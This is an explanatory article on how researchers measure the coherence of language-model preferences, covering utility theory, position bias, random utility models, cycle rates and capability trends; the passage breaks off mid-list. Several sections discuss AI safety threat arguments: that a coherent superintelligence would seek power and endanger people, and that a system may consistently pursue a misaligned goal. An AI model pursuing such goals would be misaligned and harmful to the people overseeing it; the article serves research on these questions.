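# Measuring the Coherence of AI Systems so That Models of Different Ability Can Be Compared

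## What does it mean for an AI system to be coherent?

Coherence is the degree to which an AI system's choices and actions fit together as if they served one stable set of goals. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, a program) should choose among options. Researchers now apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They test, for example, whether a model that picks one outcome over another picks it again when the question is reworded, and whether its choices across hundreds of questions fit a single ranking. Researchers call a pattern in these choices a "preference", without claiming that the model has feelings.

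### Preferences and utility

An agent that chooses among tea, coffee and water has a preference relation, which records, for any two drinks, which one the agent ranks higher or that it ranks them equal. If the agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and tea to water, then it has a utility function, which assigns numbers to options so that a preferred option gets a higher number. The numbers for tea, coffee and water could be 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 2 and 1, because so far only their order matters.

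Such numbers exist only if the record is complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two drinks, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Equal numbers represent indifference. If the agent neither prefers tea or coffee nor ranks them equal, it has a preferential gap, which numbers cannot represent because any two numbers are either equal or ordered. Transitivity means that if the agent prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, it also prefers tea to water. A cycle, such as tea over coffee, coffee over water, and water over tea, violates transitivity and would require tea's number to be higher than itself. For a finite list of options, completeness and transitivity are also sufficient, because we can number each option by how many others the agent ranks below it.

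An agent can easily produce cycles by accident. If it compares three drinks in pairs, with no ties allowed, there are eight possible sets of answers. Six are rankings and two are cycles, so an agent that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples on average.

A choice is invariant if it does not depend on irrelevant features of the question, such as the order or wording of the options. If an agent chooses tea when tea is listed first on the menu and coffee when coffee is listed first, there is a separate record of choices for each menu, so there is no single record to check for cycles or gaps.

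### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The numbers above give an order of drinks and nothing about how much better one is than another. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, in a proof of 1947, obtained more informative numbers by letting the agent choose among lotteries, such as a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of water. They assumed four axioms:

- Completeness, now for any two lotteries.
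- Transitivity, likewise.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks tea over coffee and coffee over water, some mix of tea and water is exactly as good to it as coffee for certain.
- Independence: if the agent prefers tea to coffee, it also prefers a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water. Mixing the same third thing into both sides changes nothing.

An agent that satisfies all four axioms chooses as if it had given every outcome a number and always took the lottery with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. Any agent that chooses this way also satisfies the axioms. Continuity lets us find these numbers. If tea is assigned 1 and water 0, and the agent is indifferent between coffee and the lottery with a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of water, then coffee gets 0.7. Only the zero point and the unit are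 arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

The axioms don't restrict what the agent likes or require it to calculate anything. They also rule out little until someone specifies the options, because any history of behavior maximizes a utility function that ranks that history highest, as AI Impacts noted in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021).

### Drawing preferences from a language model

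The usual method is the forced choice, a question that allows only "A" or "B" as an answer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described two outcomes to a model, asked which it would prefer, and told it to reply with one letter. Their 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. Asking about all 124,750 possible pairs would have been expensive, so they used a procedure that picks the next pairs where the ranking so far is least certain.

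These are stated preferences, because nothing happens to the model whichever letter it gives. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, by contrast, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks or two questions and then required them to start work on the one they chose.

One answer is a weak basis for either kind of record, because a model's reply is usually a random draw. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, set out the mechanism. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A fixed rule turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token. If "A" and "B" are the only candidates, with scores u(A) and u(B), the rule comes to

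P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)) / τ))

where τ is the temperature, a setting that the experimenter chooses. With a score gap of 1 in favor of A, the model answers "A" about 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. Near temperature zero it always gives the higher-scoring letter. Researchers who can inspect a model's internals read the scores directly. With the closed models of the large companies they mostly have to ask the same question many times and count.

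Repeating a question does not by itself show which features of the question led to the model's answer. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) therefore presented each pair of options in four wordings and both orders, used random labels instead of fixed letters, and sampled each version repeatedly.

### Position bias

The order of the options matters because of position bias, a tendency to pick an option because of its place in the question. The size of this bias depends heavily on the test. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) took multiple-choice questions with known answers and put the right answer in slot A for every question, then in B, C and D. Accuracy shifted by up to 56.9 percentage points for the small model Qwen3-1.7B in the worst of four set-ups. The shift averaged 4.4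 points for the much larger GPT-5.2, and DeepSeek-V3.2 showed almost none when it reasoned at length before answering. The bias was also fairly mild in *PerSo* (2026), a test of judgments about persuasion that uses subjective questions with two options. Of the 15 models tested, 12 chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time, while three leaned to the second.

Buchanan and Foster found more severe position bias when they offered models two identical investment portfolios labeled A and B. An unbiased model would give each label equal probability. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 31B put practically all their probability on one label, while the small, older Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split. Yet all twelve models favored the better portfolio whenever one had both a higher return and a lower risk. Position bias therefore mostly decides choices where a model has little other reason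 to prefer one option. This is a problem for research on preferences, because many of the interesting pairs are close in value.

The standard way to correct for a model's bias toward the first option is to ask in both orders. Suppose a model's scores favor tea over coffee by 0.5 and favor whichever option comes first, labeled A, by 2. The gap in favor of A is 2.5 with tea first and 1.5 with coffee first. Half the difference between these gaps is 0.5, which is the preference for tea without the bias. Buchanan and Foster used this correction. Counting how often the model gives each answer works less well. At temperature 1, the same model answers "A" 92% of the time with tea first and 82% with coffee first, so it picks tea about 55% of the time across both orders, compared with 62% if it had no bias. Pooling the answers from both orders stops the bias from favoring either drink, but it makes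 a real preference look weaker than it is.

Position bias can also produce cyclic preferences. If the options in each pair were randomly ordered, a model that always answered "A" would in effect choose at random, producing cycles in a quarter of triples. Wang and colleagues found that the link between capability and fewer cycles weakened when they left out the most position-biased models. They kept those models in their main result because they consider a cycle incoherent whatever its cause. That is defensible, but a reader who wants to know whether more capable models have better-ordered values also needs the result without those models.

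Tests named after the same axiom can measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's average confidence in its choices as a sign of completeness. Buchanan and Foster measure completeness as the probability that the model answers with one of the permitted letters. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) measures it as the share of questions on which the model picks the same option in both orders, so by this measure a position-biased model counts as incomplete.

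### Noise and the random utility model

Once choices are probabilities, a plain ranking no longer describes them. Researchers turn instead to a random utility model, in which each option has a fixed average value plus random noise. Mazeika and colleagues used the version that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. The momentary value of option x follows a bell curve with average μ(x) and spread σ(x), independently of the other options. The probability that the agent chooses x over y is then

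P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a distance in units of spread into a probability. Equal averages give 50%. Let tea, coffee and water have averages 1, 0 and −1, each with a spread of 1. The agent then picks tea over coffee 76% of the time, coffee over water 76%, and tea over water 92%. Ask it about each pair just once, with fresh noise each time, and about one triple in ten comes out as a cycle, although the underlying ranking never moves. A cycle among single answers is therefore poor evidence that the preferences themselves go round in a circle.

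To fit the model, researchers adjust the averages and spreads until the predicted frequencies match the observed ones as closely as possible. The closeness of that match is a measure of coherence. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested seven recent AI models and fitted one ranking per model and topic. These rankings predicted about 94% of the choices held back from the fitting.

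A single noisy ranking can fit an AI system's choices well and still miss structure in them. Chawla and colleagues tested a condition that holds when the noise is the same for every option. If tea usually beats coffee and coffee usually beats water, tea should beat water at least as often as it beats coffee, and at least as often as coffee beats water. The seven AI models they tested violated this condition more than a single noisy ranking would allow, and a mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better. The condition is stricter than Thurstone's model, in which a single ranking can violate it if some options have more noise than others. But unequal noise can't explain one of their examples. Asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman, by a wide margin, over the athlete. Thurstone's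 model rules out such a cycle because the option that usually wins always has the higher average utility, however unequal the noise.

Noise also complicates comparisons between models. Buchanan and Foster showed that drawing a token by the rule above is equivalent to adding random noise to the scores, with the temperature setting the amount. But at the same temperature, one model's choices can be much noisier than another's. In their portfolio task, an equal difference in value changed Gemma 4 31B's scores nearly forty times as much as Llama 3.1 8B's. A difference that makes Gemma almost certain of its choice therefore leaves Llama choosing almost at random, even if both rank the portfolios the same way.

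### Two findings that seem to conflict

Mazeika and colleagues reported that preferences become more orderly as models become more capable, and Wang and colleagues found the same trend in choices that models had to act on. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Hot Mess of AI* that on hard tasks the errors of larger models are as random as those of smaller ones, and sometimes more random. The two results do not directly contradict each other, since one is about choices among outcomes and the other is about mistakes on tasks with a correct result. But both were presented as findings about "coherence", and readers took them as rival answers to one question. In the discussion under a critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a reply apparently from the *Hot Mess* team conceded that the word had caused confusion. The paper now uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

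Coherence matters for safety because a system that consistently pursues a wrong goal fails differently from an erratic one. The consistent system does the same wrong thing on every attempt, and gets better at it as its ability grows. Running it again does not help, so somebody has to find the goal and change it. An erratic system fails differently each time, so its operators can often catch a failure by repeating the work and comparing results, unless the action is irreversible. Hägele and colleagues compare such failures to industrial accidents. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. That system is unsafe, but guarding against it is more like preventing accidents than defending against an adversary.

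Researchers have measured a model's coherence in five main ways: by how often its preferences are circular, how often it has no settled preference between two options, whether someone trading with it could guarantee that it loses, what share of its errors is random, and how well it keeps to a goal over time.

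## If any behavior maximizes some utility function, what is left to test?

Several of these measures compare a system's choices with those of an agent that maximizes some utility function. An old objection is that any behavior maximizes some utility function, so no system could fail such a test and passing it would tell us nothing.

### The proof

A policy is a rule that specifies an agent's next action after every possible history of observations and actions. For any policy, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which each action is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 to every other history. An agent that follows the policy gets utility 1 in any environment. This is the highest utility possible, so the policy maximizes expected utility, and an agent with any chance of departing from it does worse.

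The usual illustration is a robot that lies on the floor and twitches. It seems to have no goal, but the proof still applies to it. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes such a creature as caring only about making the right twitch at the right moment, regardless of the consequences. A utility function that gives every history the same value would also fit the robot's behavior, and would fit even a robot whose motors run on random numbers.

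The proof that any behavior maximizes some utility function does not contradict von Neumann and Morgenstern's representation theorem. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which applies representation theorems to language models, defines them as results showing that behavior satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective rationalizes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the list of outcomes as given, while the proof chooses a list on which every complete history is a separate outcome. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) similarly notes that expected utility trivially describes any behavior once it applies to whole trajectories or histories of actions.

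### How a cycle disappears

The same move works on a single cycle. Suppose an agent picks an apple over a pear, a pear over a plum, and a plum over an apple. As with the three drinks earlier, there are eight possible patterns of answers, and this is one of the two that fit no ranking.

If we also describe each option by its alternative, such as "apple when pear was the alternative", the three fruits become six options, and each appears in only one comparison. Transitivity constrains an agent only when two comparisons share an option. None do here, so all eight patterns of choice fit some ranking.

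Splitting one option into two can be enough to turn cyclic preferences into a ranking. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) retells the philosopher John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. Maurice explains that staying home looks cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. If "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of the mountains" are different options, his preferences form a ranking from best to worst: home instead of Rome, Rome, the mountains, home instead of the mountains. Any other set of answers to the three questions would also fit a ranking, because the comparisons no longer form a loop.

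Sometimes the finer description is clearly the right one. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest chooses a large apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but chooses the small apple over the large one to leave the large one for the host. The guest is being polite, and the choices make sense. But Broome worries that if any redescription is acceptable, transitivity rules out no pattern of choices, which Broome calls the emptiness problem.

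The problem is serious for a popular view of rationality that goes back to David Hume. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome defines a moderate Humean as someone who thinks no preference is irrational on its own but some combinations are. Broome argues that to count any combination as irrational, the moderate must restrict which options count as different, or require indifference between options that differ only trivially. Either restriction makes some individual preferences irrational, which a Humean cannot accept.

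Utility functions can also represent moral rules that seem to concern actions rather than results. For example, a utility function can represent a rule against lying by giving low numbers to every history in which the agent lies. *The Asymmetry Argument* sets out the strongest version of this idea, that every moral theory can be represented by some utility function. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* lists Brown as denying this for some theories, and Dreier, Peterson and Portmore as defending it for all plausible ones. A representation may also exist without anyone believing in it. Lazar's *Duty And Doubt* discusses attempts to join duty ethics to expected utility and remarks that even Isaacs (2014), who proposed one of them in *Duty and knowledge*, does not endorse it.

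### What the objection shows about AI

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used the proof to argue that coherence does not entail goal-directed behavior, meaning roughly behavior that looks aimed at some result. Shah was responding to an argument, once common in the field, that a superintelligent system will be rational, so it will satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so it will maximize expected utility, so it will seek power and endanger people. The twitching robot also maximizes expected utility, but it endangers nobody. Shah thinks advanced AI may well be goal-directed, but argues that the theorems cannot establish this without a further premise about what the system cares about.

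Grace replied that requiring entailment is too strict, because a consideration can leave every behavior possible and still make some much more likely. An agent whose preferences conflict wastes effort, so the agent, its makers and its competitors all create pressure to remove the conflict. Grace expects the resulting agent to resemble the original but waste less, and hardly ever to be one that values twitching for its own sake. In the discussion under Grace's post, the two largely agreed that the pressure applies to systems that already have goals in some weak sense, and that its strength is unknown.

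Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's logic but argued that utility maximization is still linked to goal-directed behavior. If describing a system as a utility maximizer is the *best* way to predict it, its behavior will look goal-directed. The mere fact that a system can be described this way means little.

Richard Ngo raised a more basic doubt in the same discussion, arguing that nobody has yet explained what it would mean for a real agent to be a coherent maximizer. Ngo compared the idea to health points, the number that shows how close a video-game character is to dying. One could prove theorems about health points, and they obviously have something to do with health, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would go badly wrong.

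All four writers can accept the proof, but they disagree about what one has to add to it before "coherent" rules out any behavior. Experimenters also have to choose what to add, and there are four main candidates.

### Fixing the options in advance

The most common answer is to write down the options before the test and forbid redescription afterward. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) does this with seven moral principles. It asks models which of two violations is worse and checks whether the answers fit one ranking of the seven. A fixed list excludes more as it grows:

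| Fixed options | Comparisons | Possible patterns | Patterns that fit a ranking | Share that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 7 | 21 | 2,097,152 | 5,040 | 0.24% |

With seven options, a coin-tossing model has about one chance in 400 of producing a consistent ranking by luck. Its expected share of cyclic triples stays at 25% however long the list is, since every triple involves three coin tosses. Real models answer with some randomness, so the paper works with probabilities. In its lenient version, the higher-ranked principle must win each comparison at least half the time, and in its strict version at least 90% of the time. The objection doesn't apply to such a test, because nearly every conceivable pattern of answers would fail it.

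This approach assumes that the researcher's list of options draws the same distinctions as the agent. If the list draws too few, Sen's polite guest fails the test, and if it draws too many, no agent can fail. *What We Choose, What We Prefer* requires any good account of the objects of choice to allow for agents violating the axioms, but more than one list can meet that requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes two ways to respond. One is to restrict how options are described, either by what best fits the agent's other preferences while staying simple or by what an agent could reasonably care about. The other is to stop treating expected utility as a standard that agents pass or fail, and to use it to organize what we know about their desires. A coherence benchmark grades agents, so it has to restrict the descriptions.

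Researchers who test language models already decide which options count as the same, usually without saying so. When they ask a question in both orders and treat a changed answer as an error, they assume that "tea, listed first" and "tea, listed second" are the same option. That is a restriction of Broome's kind, and it is easy to defend. It is harder to defend ignoring differences in wording. "200 of 600 people survive" and "400 of 600 people die" describe the same outcome, but a reader may reasonably suspect that whoever chose the gloomier phrase was hinting at something.

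In *Rational preference* (1996), the philosopher James Dreier proposed letting the agent's own attitudes settle such cases. If Maurice cares which alternative was on offer, he should also prefer "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering, although no one could face that choice. If he has simply not noticed the cycle, his preferences are irrational.

Mamou objects that the test wrongly fails some agents and wrongly passes others. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for a different reason, because Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed home. Her choices seem as reasonable as his, but she may well prefer mountaineering to "home instead of Rome", in which case she fails. Alanis shares Mauricette's reason but prefers "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering, so she passes, though that preference has nothing to do with why her choices form a cycle. Dreier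 could add more hypothetical comparisons, but the agent would then need to check a great many of them. This is less of an obstacle for a language model than for Maurice, since an experimenter can put any description into a question, but the answers are still only stated preferences.

We can also test directly whether a choice depends on the other options on offer. Buchanan and Foster compare a model's choice between two options with its choice between the same two on a longer menu. In their random utility model, adding options should leave the odds between the original two unchanged. If a model picks apple three times as often as pear when offered only those two, it should still do so when plum is added, for instance by picking apple 60% of the time, pear 20% and plum 20%. If the ratio changes, the gap in value between apple and pear depends on the menu, and the analyst has evidence for the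 finer description.

### Simple goals and coarse outcomes

Another way to give the test content is to limit the length of the utility function. This would rule out the twitching robot's function, which is a list of approved twitches as long as the robot's life. Fernandez's version compares computer programs that predict the system's behavior. A program that predicts the robot by printing "twitch" repeatedly is short, while one that models the whole world and searches for the action with the highest utility is much longer and predicts no better. A chess program, by contrast, is far easier to predict by assuming that its goal is to win than by tracing its code, at least for a human observer.

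This excludes goals that merely restate the behavior. It assumes a standard of simplicity, which depends on the language the programs are written in. The length of the shortest program can differ between two languages by no more than a fixed amount, but in a small experiment that amount may exceed the difference being measured. Ease of prediction also depends on who is predicting. Someone who knows nothing about computers may predict a laptop's behavior best by imagining that it wants things.

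A related restriction is on what the utility function can value. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, it can value only the state of the world at a final moment, not the steps before it. Suppose a delivery robot can end its day in the garage or the yard. It drives to the garage from the street and to the yard from the bridge, although it could have reached either place from both starting points. A utility function over final locations can explain both trips only if it ranks the garage and the yard equally. If the function could also value steps along the way, it could explain both trips by rewarding each turn the robot took. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence is about utility over some specific things, not over anything whatever.

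*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), by Ngo, shows how hard it is to choose what counts as an outcome. Its example is a traveler who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. This looks like a money pump, a series of acceptable trades that ends in a sure loss. (Whether such losses prove anything is a separate dispute, and *There are no coherence theorems* argues that people have misread the results they cite as proof.) The traveler may simply like round trips, which is a coherent preference if outcomes are whole histories. If outcomes are states of the world at a moment, the trip looks incoherent, but only if the traveler returns to the same state. Strictly, that never happens, because the traveler is now older and remembers the journey. To treat the two states as the same, an observer has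 to group states by the features that people find important.

Such grouping also excludes sensible goals. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read a certain book every year for a thousand years. No snapshot of the world would show whether the author succeeded. Compliance with a rule such as "never lie" also depends on behavior over time, so an AI system that follows its rules perfectly could score poorly on a test based on final outcomes. Ngo later lost confidence in the definitions behind this argument but stood by its broad claim that an openly subjective notion of goal-directedness is preferable to formal coherence.

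Attempts to measure goal-directedness also require choosing a utility function. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) starts with one, such as +1 if a mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. For each level of success, it considers the most random policy that reaches that level, then measures how much better the best of these policies predicts the mouse's behavior than chance does. If the mouse turns left or right and finds the cheese 90% of the time, the gain over a coin toss is about 0.53 bits, where a perfectly predictable mouse would score 1. The paper acknowledges that a mouse that *avoids* the cheese 90% of the time gets the same score. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that if both turns lead to the same result under the chosen utility function, random and optimal behavior are indistinguishable. Whether the mouse counts as pursuing that result then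 depends on the observer's ontology, the set of things and outcomes that the observer recognizes.

### Predicting new choices

A utility function tailored to past behavior can't predict the next choice. If it treats "apple when pear was the alternative" as an option of its own, the value of that option can't be used to predict the choice between an apple and a plum. Researchers can therefore fit utilities to some of a model's answers and use them to predict the rest. When each question has two possible answers, the tailored function predicts the remaining answers no better than chance, while a real ranking does much better.

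Language models pass this test comfortably. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fitted rankings that predicted between 88.9% and 100% of the held-out choices. This is a strong practical answer to the objection, because a system could easily have failed the test.

Using a fitted utility function to predict new choices assumes that they resemble the old ones. Pairs drawn at random from one list, in one format, are an easy test. Closely related options may be a harder one, and *Incoherent Values?* (2026) builds them systematically, in seven graded versions of each outcome. Choices that carry consequences are a harder test still, and *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between the fitted utilities and what the models do. Successful prediction also doesn't show what the model is ranking options by. A model that always picked the shorter description would be perfectly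 predictable, but its "utility function" would measure brevity. *Revealed Rationality* also points out that a model can satisfy the axioms while pursuing misaligned objectives.

### Looking inside the network

Grace's other argument against Shah was that coherence depends on the preferences an agent actually has, not on those an observer could invent for it. For example, suppose a couple is sitting in a parked car enjoying the view, while another couple is parked because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim. The cars behave identically for now, but only the second couple has conflicting preferences, and their car will probably drive off once they agree on what to do.

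Grace applies this to an imaginary assistant program. The program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying an extra $1 a week for morning classes they cannot attend. An observer can make these choices look coherent by supposing that the program likes agreeing to offers. But if the program wants the user to have both money and a good membership, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, that explanation is false and the program is incoherent.

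This excludes every invented utility function. It assumes that the network contains preferences separate from its behavior, and Grace grants that the coherence arguments may not apply to a system without them. Ngo objects that Grace never says what would count as such a preference, and in a footnote relies on a tendency to favor certain outcomes across many circumstances, which is also a kind of behavior.

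Experiments face the same difficulty. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple predictors to read an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, but they derived the training utilities from the model's choices. Success shows that the network carries information about its own ranking, but not that the researchers picked the right options to rank. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg argue more generally that we cannot use representation theorems to determine what an agent's utilities are.

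Every coherence score therefore depends on how the options are described, and the description can affect the score more than the model does. For example, a model might always pick the first of two drinks listed in random order. Its choices look as cyclic as coin flips if the options are described as drinks, but perfectly consistent if they are described as "the one listed first" and "the one listed second".

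## How often are a model's preferences circular?

Once researchers have fixed the list of options, they can count how often a model's choices form a cycle, in which it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. They check every set of three options for which they have all three comparisons, then divide the number of cycles by the number of these triples. Five drinks make ten triples, so one cycle among them is a rate of 10%. For a long list, researchers sample triples at random, because 500 options make more than 20 million triples.

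### What moves the cycle rate

The rate of circular preferences depends on which triples (sets of three options) the researcher counts. Buchanan and Foster look at two of the three choices first and score the triple only if those two imply a ranking of all three options. If a model picks tea over coffee and coffee over water, it should pick tea over water. If it picks tea over coffee and water over coffee, either choice between tea and water fits some ranking, so they leave the triple out. A model that chose at random would be circular on half of the triples they score, but on only a quarter of all triples.

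Noise has a larger effect. Suppose two models both rank tea over coffee over water, and their choice probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which is the same as the one for token probabilities above. One model picks the higher-ranked of two neighboring drinks 60% of the time, and the other 90%. If we ask about each pair once, the first model produces cycles in 22% of triples and the second in 2%, though their rankings are identical. Taking the majority of 21 answers per pair lowers the first model's rate to about 5%.

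### Scoring the fit of a utility function

The fit of a random utility model gives a second, more graded score. A common measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, which is the average, over all answers, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the fitted utilities gave to each answer. A confident correct prediction has a loss near 0, a 50% prediction has a loss of 0.69, and an answer given a 1% probability has a loss of 4.6. Unlike a cycle count, this score therefore penalizes a firm choice against the ranking much more than a cycle among three nearly equal options.

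The loss also goes up when a model is undecided. Even when the utilities predict exactly how often a model picks each option, the loss is 0.33 if the model picks one option 90% of the time and 0.67 if the model picks one option 60% of the time. So when a more capable model has a lower loss, its choices may fit a ranking better, or they may just be more decisive. Accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the utilities predict the more frequent choice, is less sensitive to this.

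### Fewer cycles in more capable models

Mazeika and colleagues measured misfit and cycle rate in 23 models and compared both with each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. In the first version of their paper, from February 2025, MMLU score had a correlation of −0.77 with misfit and −0.79 with the logarithm of the cycle rate. They also reported cycle rates below 1% for the largest models.

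In the version published at NeurIPS later that year, Mazeika and colleagues replaced the loss with accuracy on comparisons they had held back from the fitting. Accuracy rose with MMLU score (correlation 0.76). They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, and used the answers on 8,965 pairs to fit an average utility and a spread for each of the 500 outcomes. They ran the same procedure on random answers as a baseline. The fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's held-out choices and 50.3% of the random ones.

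The cycle rates in that comparison are harder to interpret. Converted from logarithms, they are about 33% for the random chooser and 2.5% for GPT-4o. Independent coin tosses should give 25%, so the rate was probably calculated slightly differently from a simple count of cycles, for example in how ties were treated. The 2.5% rate for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the sample, is also hard to reconcile with a rate below 1% for the largest. These discrepancies don't cast doubt on the trend, but they are reasons not to compare cycle rates from different papers.

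A rate of 1% or 2% is strong evidence that a model's choices are not arbitrary, but it is weaker evidence of how the model chooses between options of similar value. The outcomes include receiving $10, receiving a horse, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. Random triples from such a list mostly contain options that are far apart in value, where even a noisy chooser rarely reverses itself. The same model would probably produce more cycles on a list of 500 similar gifts. Weak models may also misread some options, which would raise their rates for a reason unrelated to their preferences.

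A ranking that holds for only one wording is of little interest. Mazeika and colleagues therefore refitted the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after translating the questions into six other languages, rephrasing them, adding typos and changing the labels. The new utilities correlated strongly with the old ones, so for these two models the ranking does not depend on one prompt.

A low cycle rate also does not show that a model satisfies the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utility fitted to a lottery matched the expected utility of its prizes. The mismatch shrank as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.87. They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60% of the time. Consistent choices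 between two listed options are therefore an imperfect guide to a model's open-ended answers.

### When models have to do what they choose

Wang and colleagues tested whether the trend holds when a model has to carry out its choice. Many of their 20 models score near the ceiling on MMLU, so they measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which the models ranged from 12 to 57.

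In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. The questions in nine categories, such as troubleshooting and relationship advice, came from the website Quora. Those in a tenth were based on what models write about when they can choose any subject. Each of 20 groups contained one question from each category, and every model compared all pairs within each group, which makes 900 comparisons and 2,400 triples. In another experiment, the models chose between professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark by OpenAI, and began work on the one they picked. The tasks came from nine industries, which makes 720 comparisons and 1,680 triples.

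On the Quora questions, more capable models produced fewer cycles (r = −0.67, p < 0.01). Replacing the capability index with any of six other measures, including a science exam and the model's release date, gave correlations between −0.64 and −0.82. For the professional tasks, the same six measures gave weaker correlations, between −0.41 and −0.63.

These cycle counts include the effects of position bias. To measure these effects, Wang and colleagues removed every model with a bias of at least 200 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. A model with a 200-point bias picks its favored position about 76% of the time when the two options are equally good. Llama 3.3 70B had the most extreme bias, on the professional tasks, where the odds in favor of the first option were 257 to 1.

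| Choices | Models | Correlation of cycle rate with capability | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions, all models | 20 | −0.67 | < 0.01 |
| Quora questions, without strong position bias | 14 | −0.60 | 0.02 |
| Professional tasks, without strong position bias | 13 | −0.25 | 0.42 |

The Quora result looks robust in this table, but it weakens if we rank the models and ignore the size of the differences between them. The rank correlation after filtering is −0.43, which is not significant (p = 0.13). For the professional tasks, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that weak models with strong position biases may have inflated the trend. Five of the seven models they removed there score 24 or less on the index. Losing significance does not show that the trend is absent, because with 13 models, a correlation of −0.25 is compatible with true values from about −0.70 to +0.35.

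Wang and colleagues still prefer the unfiltered results, since they count a cycle as incoherent whatever its cause. Mazeika and colleagues interpret position bias as a way of expressing indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders, but when they raised the sum to $10,000 or lowered it to $1,000, its choice no longer depended on the order. They therefore average over both orders, which turns an answer of "A" in both into a tie. As evidence for their interpretation, they point out that averaging makes the fitted utilities more accurate across many models, but this would also happen if position bias were a defect, since averaging cancels it in either case. A model that always answered "A" would have a cycle rate of about 25% by Wang and colleagues' method and only ties by Mazeika and colleagues'.

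Reasoning before answering may also explain part of the trend. On the professional tasks, position bias averaged 101 Elo points for models that could reason first and 417 for those that could not. In Wang and colleagues' sample, the six least capable models all answered without reasoning and the six most capable could all reason first, so the study can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of general capability.

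### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

A cycle count records which option won each pair but ignores how often it won. Chawla and colleagues tested strong stochastic transitivity, which does use these frequencies. Suppose a model picks tea over coffee at least half the time, and coffee over water at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to pick tea over water at least as often as it picks tea over coffee and at least as often as it picks coffee over water. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that it pick tea over water at least half the time.

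If a model picks tea over coffee 80% of the time and coffee over water 70% of the time, the strong condition requires it to pick tea over water at least 80% of the time, while the weak condition requires only 50%. A model that picks tea over water 60% of the time violates the strong condition by 20 percentage points but satisfies the weak one. At 40%, it violates both, and its majority choices form a cycle of tea over coffee, coffee over water, and water over tea.

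Unequal noise can break the strong condition but not the weak one. Violations of the strong condition are therefore evidence against a Bradley–Terry model, but not necessarily against the Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, which allows unequal noise.

### Can one noisy ranking explain the violations?

Even a model with a single ranking will violate the strong condition now and then, because a limited number of answers gives only rough frequencies. Chawla and colleagues tested whether the violations in seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) are larger than that. They used four sets of 50 items. The models judged which of two jokes is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit (from a study called the Moral Machine), which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The test has four steps:

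1. Score each item by its average win rate against the other 49.
2. Fit a curve that predicts how often one item beats another from the gap between their scores. The curve may have any shape, as long as a larger gap never lowers the predicted win rate and a gap of zero gives 50%.
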